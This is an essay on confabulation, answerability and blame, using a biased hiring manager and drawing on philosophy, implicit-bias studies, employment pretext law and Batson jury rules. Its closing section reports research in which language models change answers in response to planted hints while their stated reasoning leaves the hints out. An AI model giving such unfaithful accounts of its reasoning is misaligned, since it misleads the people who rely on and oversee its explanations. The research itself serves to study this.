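The view owes much to T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). As Hieronymi (2013) explains in *Reflection and Responsibility*, Scanlon holds that we are responsible for attitudes that, insofar as we are rational, change when our judgments about their justification change. Suppose you are angry with a friend for missing your party and then learn that her train broke down. Your anger should fade, because it depended on the judgment that she had let you down. A headache is different because it doesn't depend on whether you think you have a good reason to have it.

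Angela Smith builds on this idea in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012). She thinks you are responsible for something if it would make sense, at least in principle, to ask you to justify it. This includes most of your beliefs, desires and emotions, and much of what you notice or overlook, because these usually reflect what you take to be good reasons. It doesn't include your height, which someone might want explained but couldn't sensibly ask you to justify. Smith calls her account the rational relations view, and also defended it in a 2005 article.

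A person can be answerable for something without having done anything wrong. The manager is as answerable for a fair choice as for a biased one, but criticism is legitimate only if the choice violated a moral norm. Smith does think moral criticism always contains a demand for justification, at least implicitly, though she notes that Scanlon has since backed away from that claim.

Hieronymi reaches a similar view by drawing on the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe. When you do something intentionally, you have settled the question of whether to do it, so others can ask what reasons, if any, settled it for you. "No reason" is a good reply, which Anscombe compares to answering "none" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket. But if you say "I didn't know I was doing that," you are rejecting the question, much as you would by saying you have no pockets.

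This seems to give the manager an excuse. The manager knowingly chose the man over the woman, so they have to answer for that. But they didn't know they were favoring him because he was a man. If the woman asks why they did that, they can reply, "I didn't know I was doing it."

Hieronymi's theory makes the manager harder to excuse, because she argues that people can be responsible for mental activity without being aware of it. We can't form a belief or an intention just because having it would be useful. Someone might be happy to please their partner by *intending* to marry, so long as there was never a wedding, but they can't form the intention on those terms. We still answer for our beliefs and intentions, because they reveal what we find true or worth doing. On this account, the judge should ask whether the manager treated the man's sex as a point in his favor, with or without realizing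 it. Smith thinks someone can consciously hold egalitarian views and still take a person's race as a reason not to hire them, and that it makes sense to demand a justification for that reaction.

Perhaps the manager didn't treat the man's sex as a reason in any sense, and his file simply held the manager's attention for longer. Hieronymi describes a second kind of responsibility that might cover this. You can be open to criticism for your dog's behavior or your car's worn-out brakes even if you never decided to neglect them, because they are yours to look after. The way a manager compares candidates is arguably theirs to look after too, at least once they are in charge of hiring.

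### Shoemaker's objection

Smith is replying to an article of the same main title by David Shoemaker (2011), which distinguishes three kinds of responsibility where she sees only one. According to Smith, Shoemaker thinks an attitude can be *attributable* to you, in that it shows what you are like and lets others call you cruel or generous, even if you aren't *answerable* for it. On her reading, he thinks you are *accountable* only if you have violated a basic demand of a relationship and others may sanction you for it, which is narrower than being open to demands for an explanation or repair.

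Shoemaker's example of attributability without answerability is a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but can't stop caring about him. It would be pointless to ask her to justify this, but her love still reflects something about her. Smith replies that the mother's love does rest on reasons, such as the life they have shared. If she had given him up for adoption at birth and never seen him again, she presumably wouldn't love him.

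Smith also objects that Shoemaker's test makes people responsible for too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what some people do and feel, but if we call Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend and then learn that he has a severe case, we withdraw the criticism.

If the manager's bias is like the mother's love, we could call the manager sexist, but it would be pointless to ask for a justification. Smith admits that examples can't settle her disagreement with Shoemaker, and that no experiment has yet shown whether quick, intuitive reactions contain judgments. But the manager's case is easier, because the mother's love persists despite her assessment of her son, whereas the bias shaped the manager's own assessment. The manager came to think that education mattered more than experience for this job, and others can ask why.

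Shoemaker's other distinction rests on two stories about a married couple. In the first, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, although she has dropped hints for years that she would like something else. She is disappointed and gives up on him. In the second, she discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is merely answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs. Smith thinks he is answerable for both in the same way, and that the affairs are just much worse. Smith imagines that Martha finally loses her temper about the carnations. Nothing about George has changed, so Smith sees no reason to say he now bears a different kind of responsibility.

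A defender of Shoemaker could say that George's responsibility depends on which demand he broke, not on how Martha reacts. Smith objects that Shoemaker defines accountability partly by the broken demand and partly by liability to sanctions, which makes the dispute hard to resolve. Someone judging the manager may not have to resolve it, because treating job candidates fairly regardless of sex is a basic demand. On either view, the woman may do more than feel disappointed. The false explanation may be closer to the carnations case, at least if the manager gave it once, in passing, to a colleague.

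### Having to answer without knowing the answer

The manager can't say truthfully why they chose the man, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for them to answer for it.

Smith thinks a demand for justification makes sense even if the agent has forgotten their reasons or never reflected on them. It is enough that the agent had reasons and that we can reasonably expect them to defend those reasons. This account works well when the agent has forgotten. A director who can't remember why she closed an office ten years ago can reread the file, then either defend the decision or admit it was a mistake.

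Asking agents to answer for their acts works less well when they confabulate. The manager will readily defend the choice, but by citing a degree that didn't decide it. If a colleague proves that the degree is irrelevant to the job, the manager will still prefer men. So a person can be answerable without being able to give a true answer, but asking them for one may not achieve much.

"Why did you choose him?" can be a demand for a justification or for a causal explanation. Hieronymi's version falls between the two. She asks for the considerations the agent took to favor the act, provided that taking them that way helps explain the act. In her example, someone leaves a conference early "because there was nothing else worth seeing." This could be their reason even if it was false and didn't justify leaving. She accepts that people can be sincerely mistaken about their own reasons.

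The table applies the two demands to some of the things the manager might say.

| The manager's answer | Does it justify choosing him? | Does it explain why he won? |
|---|---|---|
| "He had the better degree." | Partly, but her experience would have justified choosing her | No |
| "I don't know." | No | No, but it doesn't mislead anyone |
| "He's a man." | No | Yes |
| "Every boss I've ever had was a man." | No | Perhaps, by explaining where the preference came from |

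The confabulated answer does best on the first demand and fails the second, but sometimes that is good enough. Suppose Sandis's Professor Moody, in a bad mood, gives an essay a low grade, and a cheerful colleague gives it the same grade for the same faults. The student has little to complain about, because the faults justify the grade.

In the hiring case, the credentials would have justified either choice. The woman needs to know what broke the tie, because a fair employer could break it by tossing a coin but not by preferring men. So the manager's answer isn't good enough for her, even if an expert on recruitment would accept it.

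### Agency through conversation

Doris denies that self-ignorance generally excuses people. He thinks that exchanging reasons can make people responsible agents even when the reasons are false.

1. Somebody asks a person why they did something, and convention requires an answer.
2. The person gives an account that makes sense of the act, whether or not it is accurate.
3. Other people accept the account, question it or suggest a different one.
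4. The account they settle on influences what the person does next, and helps them to act on their values.

For Doris, the account a person gives of themselves has to be acceptable to the people involved and motivate the person giving it, but it doesn't have to be true. Someone with a poor record of keeping promises may keep the next one because they think of themselves as a person who keeps promises. Doris's slogan for this is "agents are negotiations."

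Doris cites evidence that mistaken beliefs about ourselves can be useful. In one study, married people estimated their chance of divorce at 10% on average, and the most common answer was zero, although scientific estimates are often between 40% and 60%. He suspects that couples who think they can control the outcome are more willing to work on a troubled marriage. In a study of cancer patients, those who felt more in control were less likely to be anxious or depressed. These are only correlations, and a good marriage might just as easily be the cause of optimism as its result. But it is plausible that people try harder when they think trying will work.

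This might help in the hiring case. Suppose a colleague hears the manager cite the man's education and says, "Last spring you told us experience mattered most." The manager is embarrassed and agrees to put education first from now on. In the fall, a better-educated woman applies and gets the job. The original explanation was false, but defending it led to a fairer decision.

That happened only because the colleague remembered what the manager had said in the spring. If the colleagues share the manager's preference for men, they will probably accept the false explanation. In a commentary published with Doris's summary of his book, the philosopher Mark Alfano discusses what makes someone a good "echoer," meaning a person who reflects our descriptions of ourselves back to us. A good echoer may filter and even distort what they reflect, while a vicious one may persuade us to accept an unflattering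 or incoherent description. In the hiring case, the flattering echo harms someone outside the conversation.

Doris's own examples mostly concern illusions that benefit the people who have them. He imagines a plodding Professor Drudge who works long hours because he thinks he is talented, and eventually does work good enough to justify that belief. If Drudge is wrong about himself, the harm falls mostly on him. But the manager's illusion protects the manager and harms the woman. If she believes the decision was based on education, she may drop a justified complaint, or spend two years getting a degree that wouldn't have helped.

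Doris can accept all of this. He is explaining how people can be responsible despite knowing so little about themselves, and it doesn't follow that a false account satisfies the person they have wronged. He also says that agency requires *mutual* influence. The woman has no influence on an account that the manager and the colleagues agree on without her, so his theory gives them a reason to include her in the conversation.

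### Why people don't just say "I don't know"

The manager could have avoided misleading anyone by admitting ignorance. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people confabulate because they want to have met a rational, not moral, obligation to know the reasons for their attitudes and to explain the attitudes by citing those reasons. If you say that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua and can give no reason for thinking so, people will find fault with you. They will also find it odd if you explain your preference for a brand of yogurt by saying that the advertising made it look sophisticated. That might be the true cause, but they expect you to talk about the flavor.

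Keeling thinks this explains three patterns that other theories struggle with.

- People cite reasons when a cause would do. Participants in one choice blindness study, defending a moral view they had never chosen, said things like "innocents should never be hurt," not that their parents had drummed the idea into them.
- People do this even when nobody is listening. Timothy Wilson and colleagues told participants that no one would ever read their explanations, and they confabulated anyway, so a wish to avoid embarrassment can't be the whole story.
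- People seem to do it more for themselves than for others. In one experiment, two people took a test, and the experimenters told one that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. Each was more likely to think that the *other* person's opinion of the test depended on their score.

Keeling admits that nobody has tested the third pattern directly. The second pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, since people who have spent their lives answering "Why?" in public may keep answering it from habit when they are alone. But her theory fits the hiring case, where the manager offers the sort of reason a competent manager is supposed to have.

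If she is right, the false explanation is partly an attempt to meet a reasonable expectation, which makes it less sinister than a cover-up. On the version she favors, it also involves mishandling evidence, because people give too much weight to the fact that something *would* be a good reason and too little to awkward facts, such as not remembering having considered it. The manager looks better on Nisbett and Wilson's account, which treats the explanation as an ordinary inference from what usually moves people, with no such motive behind it.

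People are more likely to invent a reason if admitting ignorance makes them look bad, so an investigator who treats "I'm not sure what made me do it" as a respectable answer may hear it more often.

### When a false explanation does good

Jefferson discusses a case from the philosopher Jesse Summers in which someone gives money to a beggar out of fear but believes they did it because people in need deserve help. When they meet the next beggar, they will feel some pressure to give again, or at least to explain why this case is different. People also like to think well of themselves, so a false but flattering explanation can lead them to behave better. In one study, telling children that they were tidy improved their tidiness more than telling them that tidiness was important.

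The same pressures can make people worse by leading them to adjust their standards to fit their behavior. Jefferson describes how someone might excuse a small lie on the grounds that anybody would lie in that situation, and then excuse a slightly bigger one because it isn't so different. She cites a similar scenario in which a consultant gets used to overbilling clients, a little more each time. She concludes that whether a false explanation does good or harm depends on whether it appeals to a good principle.

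By that test, the manager's explanation should be harmless or even helpful, because choosing the better-educated candidate is a respectable principle. But the manager switches between that principle and another respectable one. Summers mentions that people can escape the pressure to be consistent by distinguishing the new case from the old one, and someone choosing between candidates can nearly always do that ("This job needs experience"). So a confabulation that cites a good principle is beneficial only if somebody also holds the person to it.

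Some philosophers have proposed that people earn the authority to speak about their own minds by being able to keep their descriptions of themselves consistent with what they do. They can change either their behavior or the description. Suppose a shopper wrongly says that she picked a pair of stockings for its knit, and from then on she looks for that knit and recommends it to her friends. She was wrong about the first choice, but we should now believe her when she says that she likes the knit.

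If a manager has filled 19 of 20 jobs with men and credits education for some and experience for others, we have good reason to stop taking their word about why they hire people. The manager could recover some authority about their motives by hiring the better-educated candidate for the next few years, but this wouldn't make the old explanation true or help the woman who was passed over. We also have to keep this authority separate from innocence, because an open sexist who says "I prefer men" and consistently hires them describes his motives accurately and is still to blame.

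### Blame for the explanation itself

The manager isn't lying, so if they are to blame for the explanation, it must be for something other than dishonesty. If we have to answer for our beliefs, as the answerability view holds, the manager has to answer for believing that education decided the matter. Asked why they believe this, the manager will probably remember reading about the man's degree and being impressed by it. That is evidence that they considered his education, but not that they would have chosen differently without it.

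In *The Good, the Bad, and the Blameworthy* (2005), Neil Levy objects that theories on which people are responsible for any act or attitude attributable to them give too little weight to what a person must know to be responsible. Smith denies that her theory is only about grading people's characters, but Levy's objection still applies to it. On her view, the manager would have to answer for the explanation as much after a first hire as after the twentieth. Smith could reply that being answerable only means that it makes sense to demand an answer, and that how strongly we should respond is a further question. She thinks the response should depend on how serious the failure was, our relationship with the agent, and perhaps our own moral standing. Anyone judging the agent should also consider what evidence the agent had and what they did with it.

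At one end of the scale is a manager who has just made a first hire. A colleague asks about it in the corridor, and the manager says, "He had the better degree." The manager has no record to check and no reason to doubt the explanation, and little depends on it. The error is blameless, and almost anyone would make it.

Next, suppose the woman writes to ask why she didn't get the job, and the manager replies that she was rejected because of her education. The manager doesn't check the job advertisement, which listed experience first, or their own notes, which barely mention degrees. The manager is still sincere but has been careless, because the evidence was easy to check and the woman was likely to act on the answer. We should expect people to take more care over an explanation when someone else will rely on it.

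Finally, suppose the company sends the manager a summary of their 20 decisions. The manager guesses what it will show and leaves it unopened, then tells the next woman they reject that her education was the reason. This is motivated ignorance, the most blameworthy of the three cases. It is also close to self-deception, since the manager has to suspect something to know what to avoid.

If Keeling is right, the explanation in the corridor was motivated too, so whether a confabulation is blameworthy depends on what the motive is, not just on whether there is one. Wanting to have a sensible answer ready is fairly innocent and doesn't require anyone else to lose out, but if you want to avoid finding out that you have wronged someone, you are putting your own comfort ahead of her claim to know.

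The manager can also deserve different amounts of blame for the choice and for the explanation. One manager could choose out of contempt for women and then misdescribe the choice in good faith, never having had a reason to question the explanation. Another could fairly choose the man for his references and, months later, carelessly tell the woman that he was chosen for his degree. The second manager hasn't discriminated, but they owe her a correction if she is about to enroll in a course because of what they said.

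### What the manager owes after the correction

If the manager comes to accept the evidence, they should correct any claim they made to the woman that education decided the choice. They should do this even if the original mistake was blameless, just as you should call back a stranger after innocently giving them the wrong directions. An apology for the explanation makes more sense if the manager was careless or avoided the evidence. The choice itself may call for an apology whether or not the explanation does.

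The correction should be no more certain than the evidence, because a confident confession could also be a confabulation. A manager who chose men in 19 of 20 decisions could say, "I told you his degree decided it, but my other decisions suggest that I was favoring men." If the only evidence is one decision and one suspicious comparison, it would be more accurate to say, "I can't rule out that I favored him because he was a man."

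The manager will also feel pressure to explain the mistake, and could invent that explanation too. "I was exhausted that week" or "I must have sensed that he'd fit in with the team" may be no better supported than the original story. Anyone who has just learned that they misdescribed one motive has good reason to be tentative when describing another.

Some true explanations are unhelpful too. Jefferson warns that people who describe themselves in terms of their moral failings may come to feel unable to do better, and so feel no obligation to try. "I'm biased, like everybody else" could be accurate without changing the manager's next decision. The explanation is more useful if the manager adds a step they can take, such as settling what the job requires before reading the applications, and lets colleagues see whether they take it.

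The manager should also try to undo the harm the false explanation caused. If the woman dropped a complaint because of it, the manager should support her in reopening it. Colleagues who repeated the explanation need to hear the correction too, or they will go on defending the decision in good faith. If the manager accepts the evidence but keeps telling people that the man won because of his education, the manager is no longer confabulating, because he or she now knows the explanation is false.

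## Weighing the answers and choosing a response

The judge now has three assessments of the manager, and they differ somewhat. Before relying on any of them, it helps to apply the same views to other people who misdescribe their motives, since a view that seems right about the manager may seem wrong about somebody else.

| Case | Reasons-responsiveness | Quality of will | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
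| The hiring manager | Responsible, because a strong enough reason would have changed the choice | To blame if the choice showed disregard for the woman | Answerable for the comparison and for the explanation |
| Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim and calls it weakness | Responsible, because he would presumably have told the truth if Jim's life had depended on it | Deserves praise, because he acts out of regard for Jim | Answerable, though he can't defend what he did |
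| Someone who pays into the honor box because of the pictures of eyes | Responsible, because a ridiculous price would have stopped them | Deserves little credit, because the pictures prompted the payment | Answerable for paying, but perhaps not for the pictures' influence |
| Someone who defends a choice they never made | Responsible for the defense, but not for the choice | Usually blameless, because the defense slights nobody | Answerable for the defense, and for the opinion if they now hold it |

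The verdicts differ partly because the views concern different things. Someone can have control over an act, show no disregard for others in doing it, and still owe them a justification. The manager is in that position if the bias came from an error in processing. The judge can then hold the manager responsible for an unfair decision without resenting them for it. A strict defender of the quality-of-will view might say that there is nothing for the manager to be responsible for, but would probably agree that the woman should get another interview. The disagreement matters more if the company wants to punish the manager, because punishment is hard to justify on that view if the manager showed no disregard.

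Huck is the reverse of the manager, because what he does is better than his account of it. The quality-of-will view most clearly explains why he deserves praise. Answerability fits him less well. If we asked him to justify lying to the slave hunters, he would say that he couldn't and that he should have turned Jim in. Smith could reply that the demand still makes sense, because Huck has good reasons for what he did even if he can't put them into words. But then we learn very little about a person from a bad answer.

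The coffee drinker is harder to praise if the pictures affect whether people pay, which later evidence leaves in doubt, because honesty that depends on a photograph doesn't deserve much credit. But someone who takes coffee without paying on a day when the pictures show flowers is still to blame, since the flowers don't excuse it.

Suppose researchers secretly reverse someone's answers, and that person then argues for a harsh policy they had rejected moments before. They aren't responsible for the switch, because the researchers made it, and it would be unfair to treat their argument as evidence of what they think of the people the policy would hurt. If they still support the policy a month later, it is their opinion by then, and they are responsible for it.

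### What each finding supports

Justified resentment requires evidence about the manager's attitude. A judge would need to find that the manager could have responded to reasons and showed disregard anyway, for example by knowingly skipping a precaution that protects women. The woman can resent the manager privately on weaker evidence than the company would need for a formal reprimand, because her resentment harms the manager less.

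Demanding an explanation or repair requires much less. It is enough that the manager made the decision, that the stated reason doesn't account for it, and that the woman lost out because of it. If this was the manager's first hire and the manager followed every rule, nobody has grounds to call the manager a sexist. The company can still ask for the notes and give the woman a second interview with someone else.

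A company can justify changing a procedure without a finding about any individual. If its evaluators behave like the 100 who saw a man's name, it has good reason to take names off its files, even though it can't tell which of them the name influenced. It would be unfair to reprimand all 65 who picked the file, but it would be a mistake to delay the change until one of them admitted being influenced.

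The mildest response isn't always the fairest. If a company knows that one manager despises women and responds by sending the whole office on a training day, it is avoiding an awkward conversation in a way that is unfair to the women who work there.

### How people judge someone who didn't know

Most people seem to think ignorance of a bias is at least a partial excuse. Cameron, Payne and Knobe (2010), in *Do theories of implicit race bias change moral judgments?*, asked 92 psychology students to judge someone much like the hiring manager. In one scenario, John is in charge of promotions and sometimes unfairly denies them to African Americans. Each student read one of three versions.

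- **Unaware:** John believes in equality but has a subconscious dislike of African Americans. He doesn't know about it and would reject it if he did.
- **Aware:** John believes in equality but notices a gut feeling of dislike. He disagrees with the feeling and has difficulty controlling its influence.
- **Unexplained:** John says he believes in equality, and the story gives no reason for his behavior.

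The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that John was morally responsible, that he should be punished, and that he should *not* be blamed or held accountable. When the researchers combined the answers into one score, the unaware John was rated less responsible than the aware John. Scores for the aware and unexplained versions didn't differ reliably. A second experiment with another 92 students found the same pattern. The version students read accounted for 13% of the variation in scores in the first experiment and 19% in the second.

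In the second experiment, the students also rated John's ability to control the bias, at 3.03 on average when he was unaware of it and 3.77 when he was aware. They felt less angry with him when he was unaware (1.94 against 2.43), but gave similar ratings, between 3.07 and 3.23, for how far his behavior reflected his true self. It isn't clear whether the students blamed him less because they thought he had less control, or the other way around. Cameron and colleagues suggest that some of them may have reached a moral judgment first and found reasons for it afterwards. If so, they did something similar to what the hiring manager does.

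Later studies have found similar effects. In *Consequences of attributing discrimination to implicit vs. explicit bias*, Onyeador, Daumeyer and colleagues (2019) report that people hold discriminators less accountable, and often think they deserve less punishment, when the cause is implicit rather than explicit bias. In some circumstances, people were also less concerned about the bias and less willing to support efforts to reduce it. Four follow-up studies by Daumeyer, Onyeador and Richeson (2020) are closer to the hiring case because they concern gender. Both men and women held discriminators less accountable when the bias was implicit. Women held male discriminators more accountable than men did, but this difference disappeared when the discriminator was a woman.

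Implicit and explicit bias may differ in two ways, since people who are openly prejudiced usually know about their prejudice and also accept it. The comparison between the two Johns is cleaner, because both reject the dislike and only one knows about it. But the students read in the story that John was unaware, while people in a real office often have only the manager's word for it.

### Whether the lighter judgment is fair

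On the reasons-responsiveness view, the students were partly right. Someone who doesn't know about a bias has fewer ways to control it, which justifies some leniency for a manager's first hire but much less after 20 hires. The students' average rating of the unaware John's control was near the middle of the scale, so they didn't think he was helpless.

On the quality-of-will view, being unaware isn't an excuse by itself. John dislikes African Americans whether or not he knows it, and the students didn't think his ignorance made the behavior much less his own. We may still have good reason to judge the two Johns differently. If John knows about his dislike and keeps deciding promotions alone, he shows further disregard by not asking anyone to check his decisions. We could then blame the aware John more without excusing the unaware John for the dislike they share.

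On the answerability view, the unaware John has to justify his decisions as much as the aware John does, although we might reasonably punish the unaware John less. We can't tell from the students' combined score whether they would have accepted this distinction. Perhaps they would have spared the unaware John punishment but still expected him to explain himself and reconsider the people he passed over.

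None of the views justifies caring less about the discrimination itself. Someone who lost a promotion because of a bias John didn't know he had has lost as much as someone denied a promotion by an openly racist boss.

We should also be careful about calling a bias unconscious. Reis-Dennis and Yao, in *'I Love Women'*, deny that tests of implicit bias have shown that egalitarian people often act on mental processes independent of their explicit attitudes. If they are right, a manager who sincerely claims to believe in equality may hold ordinary sexist opinions without thinking of them as sexist. On the quality-of-will view, that manager would have a weaker excuse than someone whose attention drifted to the man's file.

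### Pretext in employment law

Courts have to deal with sincere but false reasons without knowing much about the people who give them. US federal courts often use a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) when a rejected applicant has no direct evidence of discrimination.

1. The applicant shows that she was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that the circumstances suggest discrimination.
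2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the decision. At this stage, it doesn't have to prove that this was the real reason.
3. The applicant tries to show that the stated reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

The woman in the hiring case should be able to pass the first step, and the manager can satisfy the second by citing the man's education. The case then depends on what counts as a pretext. If a pretext has to be a lie, the manager's reason isn't a pretext. Some federal appeals courts have described pretext in roughly that way, and many follow an "honest belief" rule that protects employers who sincerely acted on a mistaken reason.

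The rule makes sense when an employer fires someone after a careful investigation wrongly concludes that they stole money. Although the employer was wrong about the theft, they did act on the belief that it happened. But the hiring manager is mistaken about what decided the choice, and sincerely believing it was education doesn't make that true.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject people because of their sex, and it doesn't mention sincerity. Under a 1991 amendment, it is enough that sex was "a motivating factor." An employer can avoid damages on such a claim by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway, but the employer in the hiring case couldn't truthfully show this. Cameron and colleagues quote a passage from the litigation in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, in which a woman sued an accounting firm that had held back her partnership. According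 to the passage, some people there may have been unaware of their motivation, but this "neither alters the fact of its existence nor excuses it."

A judge also can't assume that the manager invented a false reason after the decision. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) found that such justifications also arise naturally while people are evaluating candidates. The manager's notes from the day of the interviews might therefore praise the man's degree, making the false explanation look well documented.

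The Supreme Court held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) that an employee doesn't automatically win a discrimination case by proving that the employer's stated reason is false. The trial court must still decide whether the employer discriminated, because a manager might be hiding a different motive, such as favoring a golf partner.

The test's future is uncertain. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to make members of majority groups meet a higher standard at the first step. It left the three steps in place, but Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, criticized them and said he was willing to reconsider them in a suitable case. The Court may have taken up the question since then, so it is worth checking before relying on the test.

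### Neutral reasons for striking jurors

American lawyers can use peremptory strikes to remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors couldn't use these strikes to exclude people because of their race, and the ban now also applies to defense lawyers and to strikes based on sex. Offit (2022) describes the procedure for challenging a strike. The objecting lawyer must first make a plausible case that it was discriminatory. The other lawyer then gives a neutral reason, and the objecting lawyer can dispute that reason before the judge decides.

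The Supreme Court returned to the last step in May 2026. Terry Pitchford, a Black man on death row in Mississippi, had objected when the prosecutor Doug Evans struck four Black potential jurors. According to Davis Vanguard's *Supreme Court Issues Key Decisions on Jury Discrimination and Intellectual Disability Claims* (2026), Evans said that one had come back 15 minutes late from a break, two had brothers convicted of violent crimes, and the fourth was a young unmarried father, like Pitchford. The trial judge accepted these reasons without letting the defense dispute them.

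The Court held, 5 to 4, that the judge had never carried out the third step. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the defense must have a chance to argue that the stated reasons "were not the actual reasons," according to Davis Vanguard's *Supreme Court Overturns Mississippi Ruling on Racially Biased Jury Selection* (2026). On its own, that phrase would cover a sincere lawyer who is wrong about their motive. But a judge who upholds a *Batson* objection has to find purposeful discrimination, which is harder to do when the lawyer is unaware of their purpose.

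In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Sommers and Norton (2007) tested how well neutral reasons hide the influence of race. They recruited college students, law students and practicing attorneys to play a prosecutor with one jury strike left. The defendant was a Black man on trial for robbery and aggravated assault, and the case against him relied on DNA evidence. Participants had to strike either a journalist who had written about police misconduct or an advertising executive who was skeptical of statistics. The researchers varied which of the two was Black.

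Morrison reports in *Negotiating peremptory challenges* that participants struck the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white. Everyone had to strike one of the two, so they struck the executive the rest of the time, which was 47% when he was Black and 23% when he was white. But 96% of participants gave the journalist's knowledge of police misconduct or the executive's skepticism as their most important reason.

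We can apply the method we used for the 65 evaluators here too. If we ignore chance differences between the groups, race was decisive for between 24 and 47 of every 77 people who struck the Black journalist (31% to 61%). All of them could point to a real fact about him, just as the hiring manager can point to a real degree. A judge who heard only one of these explanations could not tell whether it was the person's real reason.

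Morrison thinks this is the main weakness of *Batson*. Lawyers who don't know that race influenced them can't report it, and lawyers who do know have strong reasons to hide it. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in 1986 that unconscious racism might lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant," and might lead a judge to accept that description.

It isn't clear that reminding people of the rule makes them fairer. Kennard (2011), in *Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Race-Based Peremptory Challenges*, describes a similar experiment on sex bias, in which students struck women more often than men. Telling them that the law forbids this didn't reduce the bias, but it did make them better at giving neutral explanations. In her own study of attorneys, Kennard found that a warning about *Batson* made race less likely to affect their strikes. But her attorneys were unexpectedly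 biased against the white candidate, so her results may not carry over to real trials.

Evidence from real trials is discouraging. Sommers (2009), in *On the Obstacles to Jury Diversity*, cites research on 317 capital murder trials in Philadelphia between 1981 and 1997, which found that *Batson* had no effect on prosecutors' strikes against Black potential jurors.

Judges can sometimes detect discrimination without a confession. Evans also prosecuted Curtis Flowers, and struck 41 of 42 Black potential jurors over six trials. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court noticed that some of the prosecutors' reasons for striking Black jurors applied equally to white jurors they had kept. The same kinds of evidence, a long record and a close comparison, would expose the hiring manager. But many lawyers won't have such a record, and a judge may hesitate to accuse a lawyer of discrimination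 over one doubtful strike.

### Asking how the decision looks from outside

Washington State's Supreme Court changed the test in 2018 when it adopted General Rule 37. A lawyer still has to explain a disputed strike, but the judge no longer has to find purposeful discrimination to refuse it. The judge must refuse the strike if an objective observer *could* view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The rule defines this observer as someone who knows that unconscious bias, as well as deliberate discrimination, has unfairly kept people off juries in the state.

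The rule also lists reasons that judges should presume invalid because they have been associated with past discrimination. These reasons include having a close relationship with someone who has a criminal conviction and having a child outside marriage. Under this rule, Evans's explanations for three of the four strikes in Pitchford's case would have been presumed invalid, however sincerely he gave them. Lawyers who object to a juror's behavior, such as inattention or body language, must also alert the court in time for someone to verify it.

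California passed a similar statute in 2020, which has applied to jury selection in criminal trials since 2022. It covers gender and several other characteristics as well as race. The judge must refuse the strike if there is a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would view one of these characteristics as a factor. A "substantial likelihood" is more than a mere possibility but can be less than a 50% chance, so the standard is harder to meet than Washington's "could". California judges don't have to find purposeful discrimination either.

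A company could adopt the same approach to hiring by reopening any selection in which a reasonable observer, knowing how criteria can shift, would see a substantial likelihood that sex was a factor. The manager who hired 19 men in 20 decisions could still sincerely believe in the importance of education, and the woman could get a fair hearing without anyone having to prove otherwise.

Such a low standard will sometimes catch people who did nothing wrong. A lawyer may lose a jury strike that had nothing to do with race, and a manager may have to repeat a fair selection. These small burdens seem acceptable, but it would be unfair to fire the manager or publicly call them sexist on the same evidence.

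It also doesn't answer the woman's question about whether the manager thought less of her for being a woman, even if she gets the job after all. The company could write to her, "We're reopening the selection because your sex may have affected the result," but it shouldn't say whether the manager is prejudiced unless someone has separately looked for evidence of disregard.

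## Checking an AI system's explanation of its own action

Suppose the company gives the two files to a language model instead of the manager. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces its output a word or part of a word at a time. The model recommends the man and gives his stronger education as the reason. The woman still doesn't know whether his education is why the model recommended him.

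The company can't settle this by looking up the rule the model followed, because nobody wrote one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that models develop their own strategies during training, and that its researchers don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

### Which text is the explanation?

A model can give reasons before its answer, in a step-by-step chain of thought, or after it. Each new word depends on the text so far, so an early step in the chain of thought can affect later steps and the answer. An explanation requested afterwards can't have affected the answer. The model generates it like any other text, starting from the question and its own earlier answer.

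According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. After an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, the company released a summary of the chain of thought that two human experts had produced with help from another model. A judge who receives "the model's reasoning" should therefore ask who or what wrote that version.

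An explanation is plausible if it sounds right, and faithful if it identifies what produced the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what faithfulness requires. The stated steps must affect the answer, so that replacing one with its opposite would change it. The answer must depend on those steps and not on some unstated influence. The text must disclose every important cause, though it needn't record every calculation inside the model.

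A faithful explanation can describe bad reasoning. If the model wrote "I recommend him because he is a man," and his sex did produce the recommendation, the explanation would be faithful even though the recommendation was discriminatory.

### Planted hints

To test whether an AI system's explanations of its answers are faithful, researchers often add something to a question that shouldn't affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions the addition.

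In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested the explanations of two early chatbot models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers wrote prompts in which the correct multiple-choice option always came in the same place, such as B. The models often went on to choose the option in that place when it was wrong. They gave detailed reasons but, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, never mentioned position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

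In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested a blunter hint by putting an answer in the prompt. The models usually chose that answer, though they would often have chosen another without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so about 39% of the time.

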